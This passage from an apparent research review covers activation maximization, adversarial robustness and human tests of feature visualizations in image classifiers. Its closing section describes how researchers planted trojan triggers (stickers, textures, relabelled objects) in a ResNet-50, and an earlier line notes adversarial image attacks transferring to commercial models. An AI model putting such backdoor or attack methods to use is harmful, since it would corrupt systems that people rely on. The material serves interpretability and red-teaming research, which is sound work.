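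The resulting images also depend on how training limits changes to the input. Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras and then used gradient steps to turn one into the other. When training limited the length of the change, the gradient steps added or removed stripes. When it instead limited the largest change to any single value, the classifier apparently associated horses with blue sky, and turning a zebra into a horse failed. The failed images exposed this shortcut, which a prior favouring good images of horses might have hidden.

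### The cost in accuracy

Robust and standard networks also differ in accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues report these accuracies for ResNet-50. The attack changes each test image by a vector of length up to 3.

| Data and training | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet, standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet, robust | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
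| ImageNet, robust | 57.90% | 35.16% |

On the full ImageNet, the robust network is 18 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs than a standard network. The robust network that Santurkar and colleagues used for their ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate. Standard networks must therefore use information that robust ones lack, and this information is missing from pictures made with a robust network. Some of it may be in non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class but that small changes can reverse.

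Adversarial training with a smaller ε reduces accuracy less. *MAGIC* (2022) used a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against only very small changes, that kept high accuracy and could still generate images. The method also used a generative model to narrow the search, so it does not show how good the images would be from the classifier alone. Robust gradients can help even with a strong learned prior. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), a diffusion model produced better images when guided by a robust classifier than by a standard one.

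### Small changes that people also notice

If robust networks rely on features that people use, small changes that alter a robust network's answer should also alter people's answers. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this with 119 online participants in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They changed photographs from the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet, using gradient steps computed from a standard ResNet50 and from versions trained with ε = 1, 3 and 10. They kept each changed photograph within a chosen distance of the original, up to 30, a range in which random changes do not affect what people recognize. Participants saw an image for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of nine labels.

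Image changes made with the standard network had almost no effect on which class people chose. Changes of length 30 made with the network trained with ε = 3 led people to abandon the original class in about 90% of cases. When the changes targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Mixing in a photograph of the target class, limited to the same distance from the original image, left the rate at the baseline. People chose the target class 55% of the time when the starting images were photographs from the internet and 70% of the time when they were pure noise, although for some classes the pictures that started from noise often looked unconvincing.

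This is stronger evidence than the side-by-side pictures, because people who did not know the target named it from a brief view. The changes to the images were ten times as large as those used in training, so the robust networks had learned something that holds well beyond the region they were trained on. However, people typically needed changes about twice as large as another robust network of the same kind did to be misled equally often. Training with ε = 1 gave changes that worked much less well on people, and ε = 10 was slightly less efficient than ε = 3, in line with the intermediate optimum that Srinivas and colleagues found for gradients.

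The experiment shows that people can see and make sense of the robust network's features for a class. It does not show that people and the network reach their answers in the same way, and choosing among nine labels is easier than naming a picture freely.

### Larger models and newer training methods

Most of this evidence comes from ResNets trained on ImageNet or smaller data sets. Training large models on more data has not by itself made them robust. Fort and Whitaker noted in 2025 that small changes to an image still fool CLIP, and that attacks transfer to commercial models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. In their view, no method had yet solved the problem at scale.

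*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) indicates that CLIP is far from the condition that Srinivas and colleagues describe. It examined the set of images whose similarity to a given text is at least 0.6. Photographs usually reach only about 0.3 for a caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise reaches about 0.25. For images of 32 × 32 pixels, the high-similarity set had about 100 times as many dimensions as natural images do. A search without a prior can therefore change an image in many ways that photographs never vary and still keep its similarity well above that of a real photograph.

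Methods for training robust classifiers increasingly use image generators. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trained small classifiers on the fixed internal activations of diffusion models. These classifiers gained meaningful robustness on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 without full adversarial training, but were less accurate than the best adversarially trained networks on both ordinary and attacked images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) kept adversarial training and added images generated by a diffusion model and a loss term that aligns the classifier's internal activations with the diffusion model's. Together, these additions consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

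More robust networks may not give clearer optimized images, given the decline that Srinivas and colleagues observed in very robust networks. These methods change what an unconstrained search would test, because the classifier's training includes a model of what photographs look like as well as the rule that small changes keep the label. If the search then produces whole, realistic objects, some of that realism may have come from the diffusion model. It would still be part of the classifier, because the search follows only the classifier's response.

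## What the need for a prior shows about what networks have learned

Activation maximization on a standard network usually produces recognizable pictures only with a prior, even though the same network classifies photographs well. Researchers have drawn seemingly conflicting conclusions from this. Some take the fooling images as evidence that networks learn a few distinguishing details of each class, not whole objects. Others take the recognizable pictures as evidence that networks do store what objects look like. A third view is that networks use the unrecognizable patterns, and a prior hides them.

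### Details or whole objects

The argument from fooling images has two premises:

1. A search can find images without any whole object that a network labels with near certainty.
2. A network that had learned the structure of whole objects would give such images low confidence.

If both premises hold, the network has learned only details that tell the classes apart. The searches without a prior establish the first premise. The second is doubtful for a reason that Nguyen and colleagues gave as their leading explanation of fooling images.

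A discriminative model, such as a classifier, learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given an image. It divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class, and a region can be far larger than the part that the training photographs occupy. An image deep inside a region can therefore get very high confidence even if it barely resembles a photograph. A generative model learns p(x, y), the joint density of images and labels. This also gives p(x), the density of the image, so one can discount the label when p(x) is very low.

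Even a perfect classifier behaves this way. In the earlier example of two classes of two-number images, the most accurate classifier has weights (0.1, 1), and 0.1x₁ + x₂ is the log odds of the first class. The average image of that class, (5, 0.5), gets a probability of 73%. The image (0, 10) gets 99.995%, although its fine coordinate lies 9.5 standard deviations from the class average. This is correct, because the first class is about 22,000 times as likely as the second to produce that image. Both are extremely unlikely to produce it, but p(y|x) does not measure how unlikely the image is.

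Fooling images show that a network can be highly confident without a whole object in the image, but not whether it uses whole objects when it classifies photographs.

### A classifier that sees only small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a classifier that cannot use whole objects and measured how well it did. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 filters replace most of the 3 × 3 filters, so each entry of the last convolutional layer depends on only a small square of the image. The network computes class scores for each square separately, averages them over the image and applies the softmax. The arrangement of the squares therefore makes no difference, and a picture of five loose wheels would score higher as a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle.

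With squares of 17 × 17 pixels, a BagNet had the correct ImageNet class among its top five for 80.5% of photographs, about the same as AlexNet. With squares of 33 × 33 pixels, it did so for 87.6%. The squares that gave the strongest evidence for the tench, a fish, often showed the fingers of a person holding it. A network can therefore reach AlexNet's accuracy without any information about how an object's parts fit together, so good accuracy on ImageNet doesn't show that a network has learned this.

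Brendel and Bethge also checked whether ordinary networks work like BagNets. They scrambled photographs in a way that kept the statistics of VGG-16's activations but not the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled photographs much harder to recognise. This test favours VGG-16, because the scrambled photographs match the statistics of its activations.

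A masking test avoids the problem. In a BagNet, masking several distant squares at once lowers a class score by exactly the sum of the drops from masking each one alone. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks. When Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small patches that were most important according to a BagNet's scores, the leading class still had an average probability of 0.19 in VGG-16 and 0.39 in ResNet-152.

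The conclusion that the network relies on local details was roughly right for VGG-16 but less so for ResNet-152. These tests date from 2019 and covered only convolutional networks. Vision transformers can relate distant parts of an image directly, yet the one Gupta and colleagues tested was the easiest of their three networks to fool with noise. How easily noise fools a network is therefore a poor measure of how much global structure it uses.

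### How much of a picture a classifier can supply

The opposite conclusion also rests on two premises:

1. A search on a classifier, with a prior, gives a picture that people recognize as a dog.
2. The content that makes the dog recognizable comes from the network.

If so, the network has stored what dogs look like. When the prior contains no information about objects, the second premise holds at least in part, as with the dumbbell's arms. Bayes' rule shows how large that part can be:

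p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y).

The left side describes what images of class y look like. A classifier supplies p(y|x), while p(x) has to come from somewhere else.

Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the classifier's factor differs little among images classified with high confidence. AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% for photographs that it classified correctly, so a fooling image at 99.99% gets a factor 15% larger than a typical photograph. The photograph can rank above the fooling image only if its p(x) is higher.

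The classifier's factor still rules out most images. A photograph of a cup may have a probability of 0.0001 for "dog", far below any photograph of a dog. The classifier therefore contributes the features that separate dogs from the other classes, and the list of classes determines how much of a dog's appearance these features cover. A classifier for dogs and cats alone could ignore the features they share, such as fur and eyes, which the prior would then have to supply. If the list also includes cups and buses, fur and eyes help to separate dogs from those. Captions draw finer distinctions than class labels do, which may help explain why Fort and Whitaker got whole scenes from CLIP.

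A classifier does not determine p(x|y), the distribution of images within each class, however accurate it is. If people started taking twice as many beach photographs of dogs and twice as many of cats, typical pictures of both animals would change, but the probability that a given picture shows a dog would not.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Most searches maximize a logit, which has no upper limit, so a logit could contain information about appearance that the probability lacks. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the network's predictions do not constrain this extra information.

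Take any function g(x) of the image and add it to every logit f_i(x). In the softmax, each exponential gains the same factor, and the factor cancels:

exp(f_i + g) / Σ_j exp(f_j + g) = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j).

Adding the same function g(x) of the image x to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 67%, and so do logits of 5, 4 and 3. The loss on each image and the gradient of that loss therefore stay the same, but the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g, so the image that maximizes the logit can change too.

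The two classes of two-number images show how far the picture can move. Let the logits be 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂ for the first class and the negative of that for the second, which gives the right odds. Now add

g(x) = −½((x₁ − 7)² + (x₂ + 2)²)

to both. The first logit is then largest at (7.05, −1.5) and the second at (6.95, −2.5). Both pictures mostly show the point (7, −2), which has no influence on any prediction. In a network for photographs, a suitable g could place a teapot there, and a search on any class would return something like a teapot.

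The difference between the two pictures is (0.1, 1), which equals the classifier's weights. So, at least in this simple case, comparing the pictures of several classes can recover information that a single picture doesn't show.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses the same freedom in the logits to alter the heat maps that explain individual classifications. The argument does not apply directly to hidden neurons, because later layers use their activations and would have to cancel whatever g added.

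Switching to the class probability removes the effect of g but does not make the gradient reliable. Srinivas and Fleuret add a wave of height ε and very high frequency m to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε but can change its slope by up to mε for each pixel. A search that averages over random shifts and noise would probably smooth out much of the wave.

This shows what is possible, but trained networks need not contain a troublesome g. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why logit gradients in ordinary networks have visible structure. They treat each logit as the logarithm of a density, up to a constant, so maximizing the logit finds the most probable image under the network's model of the class. They hypothesize that the gradients look sensible when this implicit density resembles the real density of photographs.

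To test it, they trained four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was trained normally. The second was trained with a score-matching penalty, which pushes the gradient of the logit towards the gradient of the log density of the training images. The third had a penalty with the opposite effect, and the fourth had a penalty on the length of the logit's gradient. They then ran gradient ascent on the logits and used a separate classifier to predict the class of each resulting image.

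| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Optimized images that the separate classifier identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The network with the worst pictures classified photographs better than the network trained with score matching, so how recognizable the pictures are depends heavily on something other than classification accuracy. None of the pictures looked realistic. The simple gradient penalty beat score matching, which the hypothesis did not predict and Srinivas and Fleuret did not explain. They advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers because the gradients describe the implicit density.

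That advice is probably too strong for searches with a prior. An image made by maximizing a logit mixes what separates the classes with whatever the shared part g contains. So we can't safely assume that every visible feature matters to the classification, but some still do.

### Reading a classifier as an energy model

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, put the freedom in the logits to use. An energy-based model turns a score for each image into a density in the same way as the regularized search objective earlier, by exponentiating it and dividing by the total Z. Applied to the logits, this gives

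p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z and p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z.

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the ordinary softmax, so any classifier also defines a density over images, with no change to its weights. Adding 3 to every logit for one image leaves its label probabilities unchanged but makes the image about 20 times as probable relative to other images.

Grathwohl and colleagues conclude that every standard classifier contains a hidden generative model. This does not show that classifiers store what objects look like, because the formula holds for any network, including one with an arbitrary g, whose hidden density need not resemble that of photographs. In the ordinary network of Srinivas and Fleuret, noisy images had a higher density than real ones. A search that climbs such a density will tend towards noise unless a prior constrains it. The need for a prior is therefore evidence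 about the hidden density, which ordinary training barely constrains.

Grathwohl and colleagues then trained that quantity, log Σ_y exp(f_y(x)), as well. Their program generates images by gradient ascent on it, adding a little noise at every step. It then adjusts the weights to raise the quantity on photographs and lower it on the generated images, while also reducing the usual classification loss. This amounts to running activation maximization inside the training loop. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network, JEM, classified 92.9% of photographs correctly, compared with 93.6% for the same design with ordinary training.

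The team then started from noise and searched for images that each network labelled "car" with a probability above 0.9. The ordinary network produced unstructured noise. An adversarially trained one produced images with some structure that still looked unrealistic. JEM's images showed parts of cars and properties of natural images. The search used only p(y|x), so training the density had changed which images the classifier accepted as cars. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' explanation, although the evidence is a handful of 32 × 32 pixel pictures of one class. JEM's training was also unstable, and the team regularly had to restart it.

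A density p(x) may not be enough to detect fooling images. Grathwohl and colleagues tested whether several networks trained on CIFAR-10 could tell its photographs from pictures of house numbers. Glow, a generator that computes an exact density for any image, ranked the CIFAR-10 photograph higher in only 5% of comparisons. JEM's density did so in 67%, and an ordinary classifier's top class probability alone did so in 93%. House numbers are real photographs, not images designed to fool a classifier, so the ordinary classifier's success here does not extend to fooling images.

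### Training on the unrecognizable patterns

The third view is that the patterns themselves are informative. Its premises are:

1. A search without a prior finds the patterns that raise a network's response most.
2. Such patterns also occur in real photographs, where they help to predict the class.

A prior that removes the patterns would then remove part of what the network has learned. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provides the main evidence for the second premise.

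They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst small change to the image. In the two-class example, the coarse number is useful and robust. The fine number is useful but not robust, because a change of length 1 moves its average for the first class from 0.5 to −0.5.

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features fit the labels:

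1. Train a standard classifier on ordinary photographs.
2. Pick a wrong target class for each photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule that, for example, turns every cat into a deer. (The random choice sometimes lands on the true class.)
3. Change the photograph slightly until the classifier assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the changed photograph with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and test it on unchanged photographs with their true labels.

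For CIFAR-10, the change had a length of at most 0.5, which is about two of the 256 brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible content would call real cats deer and get almost everything wrong.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
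|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks could only have learned to recognize real cats from patterns that people do not notice, so these patterns must be present in real photographs of cats.

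In a companion experiment, they filtered the data the other way, rebuilding each training image to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images. Some of a network's fragility therefore comes from the data.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that imposing priors on explanations hides features that are predictive for standard models. They argue that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

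### Replies and limits

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments from the journal *Distill*, with replies. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had doubted the result, but it held when they rebuilt the experiment independently.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested whether the new network could have learned from faint traces of visible features in the small changes. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features that provably survive small changes. With random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs, so traces of visible features explain some of the new network's accuracy in that version. With the fixed rule, the classifier reached 6.81%, which is below chance, so the new network's 43.7% accuracy in that version is the more reliable result.

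In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that not all such patterns are useful. He searched for changes that mislead one network but not ten others trained from different random starts. These changes misled the target network 99.3% of the time, but only 1.7% of them also misled a newly trained network, compared with 82.5% of ordinary changes. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the new network classified 2.8% of real photographs correctly, compared with 33.2% when he used ordinary changes. It had learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels.

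Such patterns are accidents of one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that networks could not learn useful features from the patterns that did not transfer, which strengthens the link between whether a pattern transfers and whether networks can learn from it.

It is less clear how much weight networks give to the useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues report that their fixed-rule networks followed the hidden patterns more than the visible content. In Nakkiran's replication, the networks also followed the hidden patterns more when he limited the length of the change (33.2% against 27.3%), but they followed the visible content more when he limited the largest change to any single value (40.4% against 23.7%).

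Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, found that networks also learn to classify real photographs from other wrongly labelled data, such as a model's own errors or its predictions on unrelated images. The changed photographs may therefore just pass on the first network's behaviour to the second. Ilyas and colleagues agree, but argue that this could work only if the first network had useful features to pass on. Nakkiran's patterns support their argument, since images that fit the first network's answers taught the second network nothing about the true classes.

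Some of the patterns in "unrecognizable" images are partly visible to people who look for them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels that computers would assign to adversarial images and did well above chance for most of them. Researchers still disagree about where the patterns come from. Another candidate, named in the title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

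For activation maximization, the larger gap is that Ilyas and colleagues studied changes to photographs that a person would hardly notice, whereas activation maximization makes an image from scratch. A search without a prior ends up far from any photograph and also picks up the fine grid patterns that downsampling layers put into the gradient. The resulting image can therefore mix useful non-robust features with accidents of one network and by-products of its design, and the image alone doesn't show which is which. A prior removes some real information, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, but it also removes the accidents and by-products.

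### Which conclusions can hold together

The moderate versions of these conclusions are compatible. A standard classifier can use local details, faint patterns and some relations between distant parts, because each helps to predict the label. A prior then brings out the part of this mixture that resembles photographs. The strong versions conflict because a network cannot both lack representations of whole objects and store their appearance, and because a recognizable picture cannot fully describe what a network has learned if much of its accuracy comes from patterns people miss.

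BagNets can help test whether a whole object in a picture comes from the network or the prior, because their class scores do not depend on how distant parts fit together. If a search with a learned prior produced an intact dog for a BagNet, the prior would have arranged the parts, and an intact dog from ResNet-152 with the same prior would be weak evidence that ResNet-152 had learned the arrangement. If the same prior gave scattered pieces for the BagNet and a whole dog for ResNet-152, the difference would come from the networks.

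One can separate what the classifier has learned about a class from the shared function g by maximizing the target's logit minus the average of all the logits. Adding g to every logit leaves this difference unchanged, and the difference has no upper limit, so it avoids the vanishing gradients of the softmax. If the recognizable content disappeared under this objective, it had come from g. Simonyan and colleagues got less clear pictures when they maximized probabilities, which could be because the content came from g or because probabilities are harder to maximize.

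The patterns from an unconstrained search are useful features if other networks can learn from them. Yin and colleagues' student networks learned almost nothing from images made without a prior. Networks learned far more from the patterns of Ilyas and colleagues, but those patterns were added to photographs. A direct test would add the pattern that a search finds for one class faintly to photographs of other classes, then show the results to networks trained from other random starts. If these networks' predictions also shifted towards the class, the pattern would be a feature that several networks share. If only the original network's predictions shifted, the pattern would be an accident of that network, like those Nakkiran described.

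## Whether optimized images help people predict and find what a network does

Researchers make optimized images to learn what a network responds to. They can test whether people do learn this by asking questions with known answers, such as which of two photographs excites a unit more. Ratings of how clear a picture looks, such as those Görgün and colleagues collected for *VITAL* and Zhou and colleagues collected for EnergyDPS, cannot show whether people have learned what the network responds to.

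### Choosing the photograph that excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested optimized images made with the method of Olah and his coauthors. They used GoogLeNet, the network on which that team had worked. Each trial went as follows:

1. The experimenters choose a channel and average its activation over all positions in the image.
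2. The participant sees nine images that excite the channel strongly and nine that excite it as little as possible. Either all 18 are optimized images or all 18 are ImageNet photographs.
3. The participant also sees two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and picks the one that excites it strongly.

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimized images and 92% with photographs from the dataset, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They did little better than chance when they saw only the two new photographs, so the optimized images helped, but less than the dataset photographs. People were also more confident with the dataset photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds sooner.

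A rough conversion makes such figures comparable with those from tasks that have more options. Suppose that a person either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If the share of known answers is k and the chance level is c, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (accuracy − c)/(1 − c).

In a two-way choice, an accuracy of 82% corresponds to knowing the answer 64% of the time and guessing otherwise, and 92% corresponds to knowing it 84% of the time.

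A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, reproduced the result. The 13 participants without expertise did about as well as the experts. With a single strongly exciting image, accuracy was 64% for optimized images and 73% for photographs. With all 18 images, it was 72% for optimized images and 91% for photographs, so extra photographs helped much more than extra optimized images.

The first experiment also included channels that Olah's team or the experimenters had picked because their pictures looked interpretable. Accuracy was slightly but not significantly higher for these than for randomly chosen channels. The pictures researchers select for publication may therefore look better than average without being much more useful.

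One objection is that the task favours photographs. Suppose a channel responds to dog snouts, and the photographs that activate it most also show lawns. A lawn in one of the two new photographs is a good clue even if the channel ignores grass, because the new photographs come from the same collection. Olah and his coauthors counted such incidental content against dataset examples, but it helps people do this task.

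Borowski and her coauthors reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images, so the test should use natural images. That is fair if the goal is to predict a unit's response to ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show which kind of image better helps people tell whether the unit responds to the snout or the lawn.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

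To test that separation, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people to predict how hiding part of an image changes a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly excites a GoogLeNet channel and tried a square of 90 × 90 pixels at every position. They kept two copies, one with the square where it lowered the activation most and one with the square where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the channel more.

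Someone who knows that the channel responds to snouts should choose the copy with a visible snout, whether or not the lawn is visible. If optimized images show only what causes the response, as their advocates claim, they should help people most on this task.

The team recruited 323 people online and assigned each to one kind of reference image. These included optimized images, photographs, a mixture of the two, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that mattered most to the channel. The table shows their results alongside those of the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

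| Reference images | Choosing the photograph that excites the unit | Choosing the covered copy that still excites it |
|---|---|---|
| None | near 50% | 60% |
| Optimized images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Mixture of both | not tested | 66–67% |
| Blurred photographs | not tested | 66–67% |

The 10-point lead of photographs disappeared. This fits the idea that part of the lead came from incidental content such as grass, which doesn't help people decide whether a hidden snout matters. The two experiments also differ in other ways. The team checked one of these, the online setting, by repeating the earlier task online with some of the same channels, and photographs still led.

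Optimized images were not the most helpful here either, and all the reference images helped only a little. People were right 60% of the time without reference images, presumably because they guessed that the main object mattered. Always choosing the copy with the less obscured main object was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose hidden area had varied less. By the conversion above, reference images raised the share of answers people knew from 20% to about 34%.

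The two first authors took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points better, so careless participants do not explain the low scores. Some trials were hard because the two squares had similar effects on the channel, and accuracy tended to rise with the difference between those effects. For many units, performance was close to chance with every kind of reference image, which makes it hard to detect an advantage for any of them. Each average also has an uncertainty of 3 to 5 points, which could hide a small difference.

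The blurred photographs showed people which part of each image mattered, but they were no more useful than whole photographs. People still had to work out what the sharp patches had in common and recognize it in a new photograph.

Fel and colleagues used the covering task to evaluate MACO. They assigned 191 people to four groups. One group saw pictures made with Olah and colleagues' method, one saw MACO pictures with the transparency map, one saw MACO pictures without it, and one saw no pictures. The units were class outputs of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. They report that both the kind of picture and the network significantly affected the odds of a correct choice among the 174 people in the analysis. No group saw dataset examples, so the experiment cannot show whether MACO pictures would help people more than dataset examples would.

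### Larger networks

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and its units might have been unusually easy or hard to understand, so Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the task of choosing between photographs on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million. They also included two vision transformers, two networks trained on 400 million images with captions, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly selected units.

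With photographs, accuracy was about 80% for every network, and the larger and newer ones were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Accuracy was higher with photographs than with optimized images on every network tested with both. The team made no optimized images for the two vision transformers because they considered one step of the available procedure hard to justify. Accuracy with optimized images tended to be lower for networks that classify better, a trend that did not appear with photographs.

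That decline may be due more to the search than to the networks, because researchers had developed most of its settings on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by stopping each search at a comparable relative activation and adjusting the strength of the term that keeps the pictures varied, but they left the other settings unchanged. If those settings suit GoogLeNet best, the pictures would be worse on other networks even if the units were equally easy to understand.

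People did substantially better with optimized images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those from the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than with those from every other network except GoogLeNet. This supports the earlier finding that robust networks give clearer pictures. Photographs were still far more helpful than optimized images.

The 80% figure also depends on the test photographs, which Zimmermann and colleagues took from the two extremes of each unit's activation range. Performance dropped sharply when they used photographs with less extreme activations. Knowing what a unit responds to most strongly evidently helps people much less in predicting its response to ordinary images.

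### Right answers from uninformative images

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) exposed another weakness of the two-way choice. In each trial, the participant also sees images that excite the unit as little as possible. If these all show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs, the other is probably the right answer, and the participant can choose it without any idea of what the unit responds to.

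To measure this effect, Colin and his coauthors replaced the strongly exciting photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

The new baselines reverse the order of two networks in the 2023 study. People scored higher for ResNet-50 (83%) than for ViT-B/32 (80%), but the gain over the baseline is 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32. Comparisons between optimized images and photographs on one network are less affected, since both groups could use elimination. But the images that excite a unit least also differed between the groups, and photographs may make elimination easier, which could explain part of their lead. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, however, photographs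 did better even when people saw only a single strongly exciting image.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people can't solve by eliminating wrong options. In the first, people click where in a new photograph they expect a feature to respond. A click on a spot with the feature's average response scores 50, and a click on the strongest spot scores 100. In the second, they describe the feature in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The features came from sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled photographs, and four were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections and used as the basis for many applications. The team analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

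| Model | Training | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People found the features of the more capable foundation models harder to locate and describe than those of ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. The best predictor of a model's scores was how tightly its features concentrate on small parts of an image. Confidence was a poor guide to performance, since people were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located least well and described least consistently.

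For every feature, participants in this study saw a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly excite the feature, and heat maps marking where it responds in each photograph. Since everyone saw all three, the scores do not isolate the effect of the MACO image. The heat maps may account for much of the success in the clicking task because they mark the feature's location directly. If MACO works less well on some models, that could also contribute to the differences between them, although the photographs and heat maps would limit this effect.

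### Finding a trigger planted in a network

Dataset examples can only show what is in the dataset, but a network may also react to something its users have never photographed. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether synthesized images can reveal such reactions. They planted 12 faults, called trojans, in a ResNet-50, so they knew what people should find.

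They planted each one by training the network further on ImageNet with a few altered examples:

- **Patches.** They pasted a small picture, such as a smiley emoji, into some photographs and labelled these "bullfrog".
- **Styles.** They redrew photographs in the texture of something else, such as a jaguar's coat, and labelled them "vizsla", a breed of dog.
- **Natural objects.** They relabelled some photographs that already contained a particular object. Those with a fork became "cicada".

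The four patches changed the network's answer to the planted class in 92% to 98% of cases, the four styles in 82% to 100% and the four natural objects in 31% to 43%.

The team then compared nine ways of synthesizing images for the planted class without access to data containing the trigger. For each method, they produced 100 images per trojan and kept the ten that best met the search's objective. One hundred people per method looked at these images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

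Four of the methods were versions of activation maximization. Each searched using either Fourier coordinates or a CPPN, a small network that computes a colour from each pixel's position, and targeted either the class output or hidden neurons that strongly affect it. There was no compelling evidence that the Fourier searches succeeded with either target. The CPPN search on the class output was among the best of the nine methods.

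The two searches on the class output used the same network and target and differed mainly in their coordinates, so the choice of prior determined whether the pictures helped people find a known fault. Casper and colleagues do not explain why the CPPN did better. One guess is that its tendency to draw smooth shapes with definite outlines suits stickers and doughnuts.

The other successful methods searched for a patch that changes the network's answer when pasted into photographs. Two of them used an image generator as a learned prior. A third, SNAFUE, started from such synthetic patches, then looked for patches of real photographs that produce similar activations in the network, and showed people those. The four best methods averaged 50% correct or less. With eight options, the conversion used above means people knew the answer at most 43% of the time. No method worked for the styles.

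People who saw the images from all nine methods together did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. Casper and colleagues suggest that each method's prior brings out different features, so a set of methods covers more than any single one.

Activation maximization can miss the trigger in this task because the network still recognizes real bullfrogs. A search on the "bullfrog" output can succeed by drawing a frog, without ever producing the smiley. If ten pictures show no trigger, that is weak evidence that the network has none.

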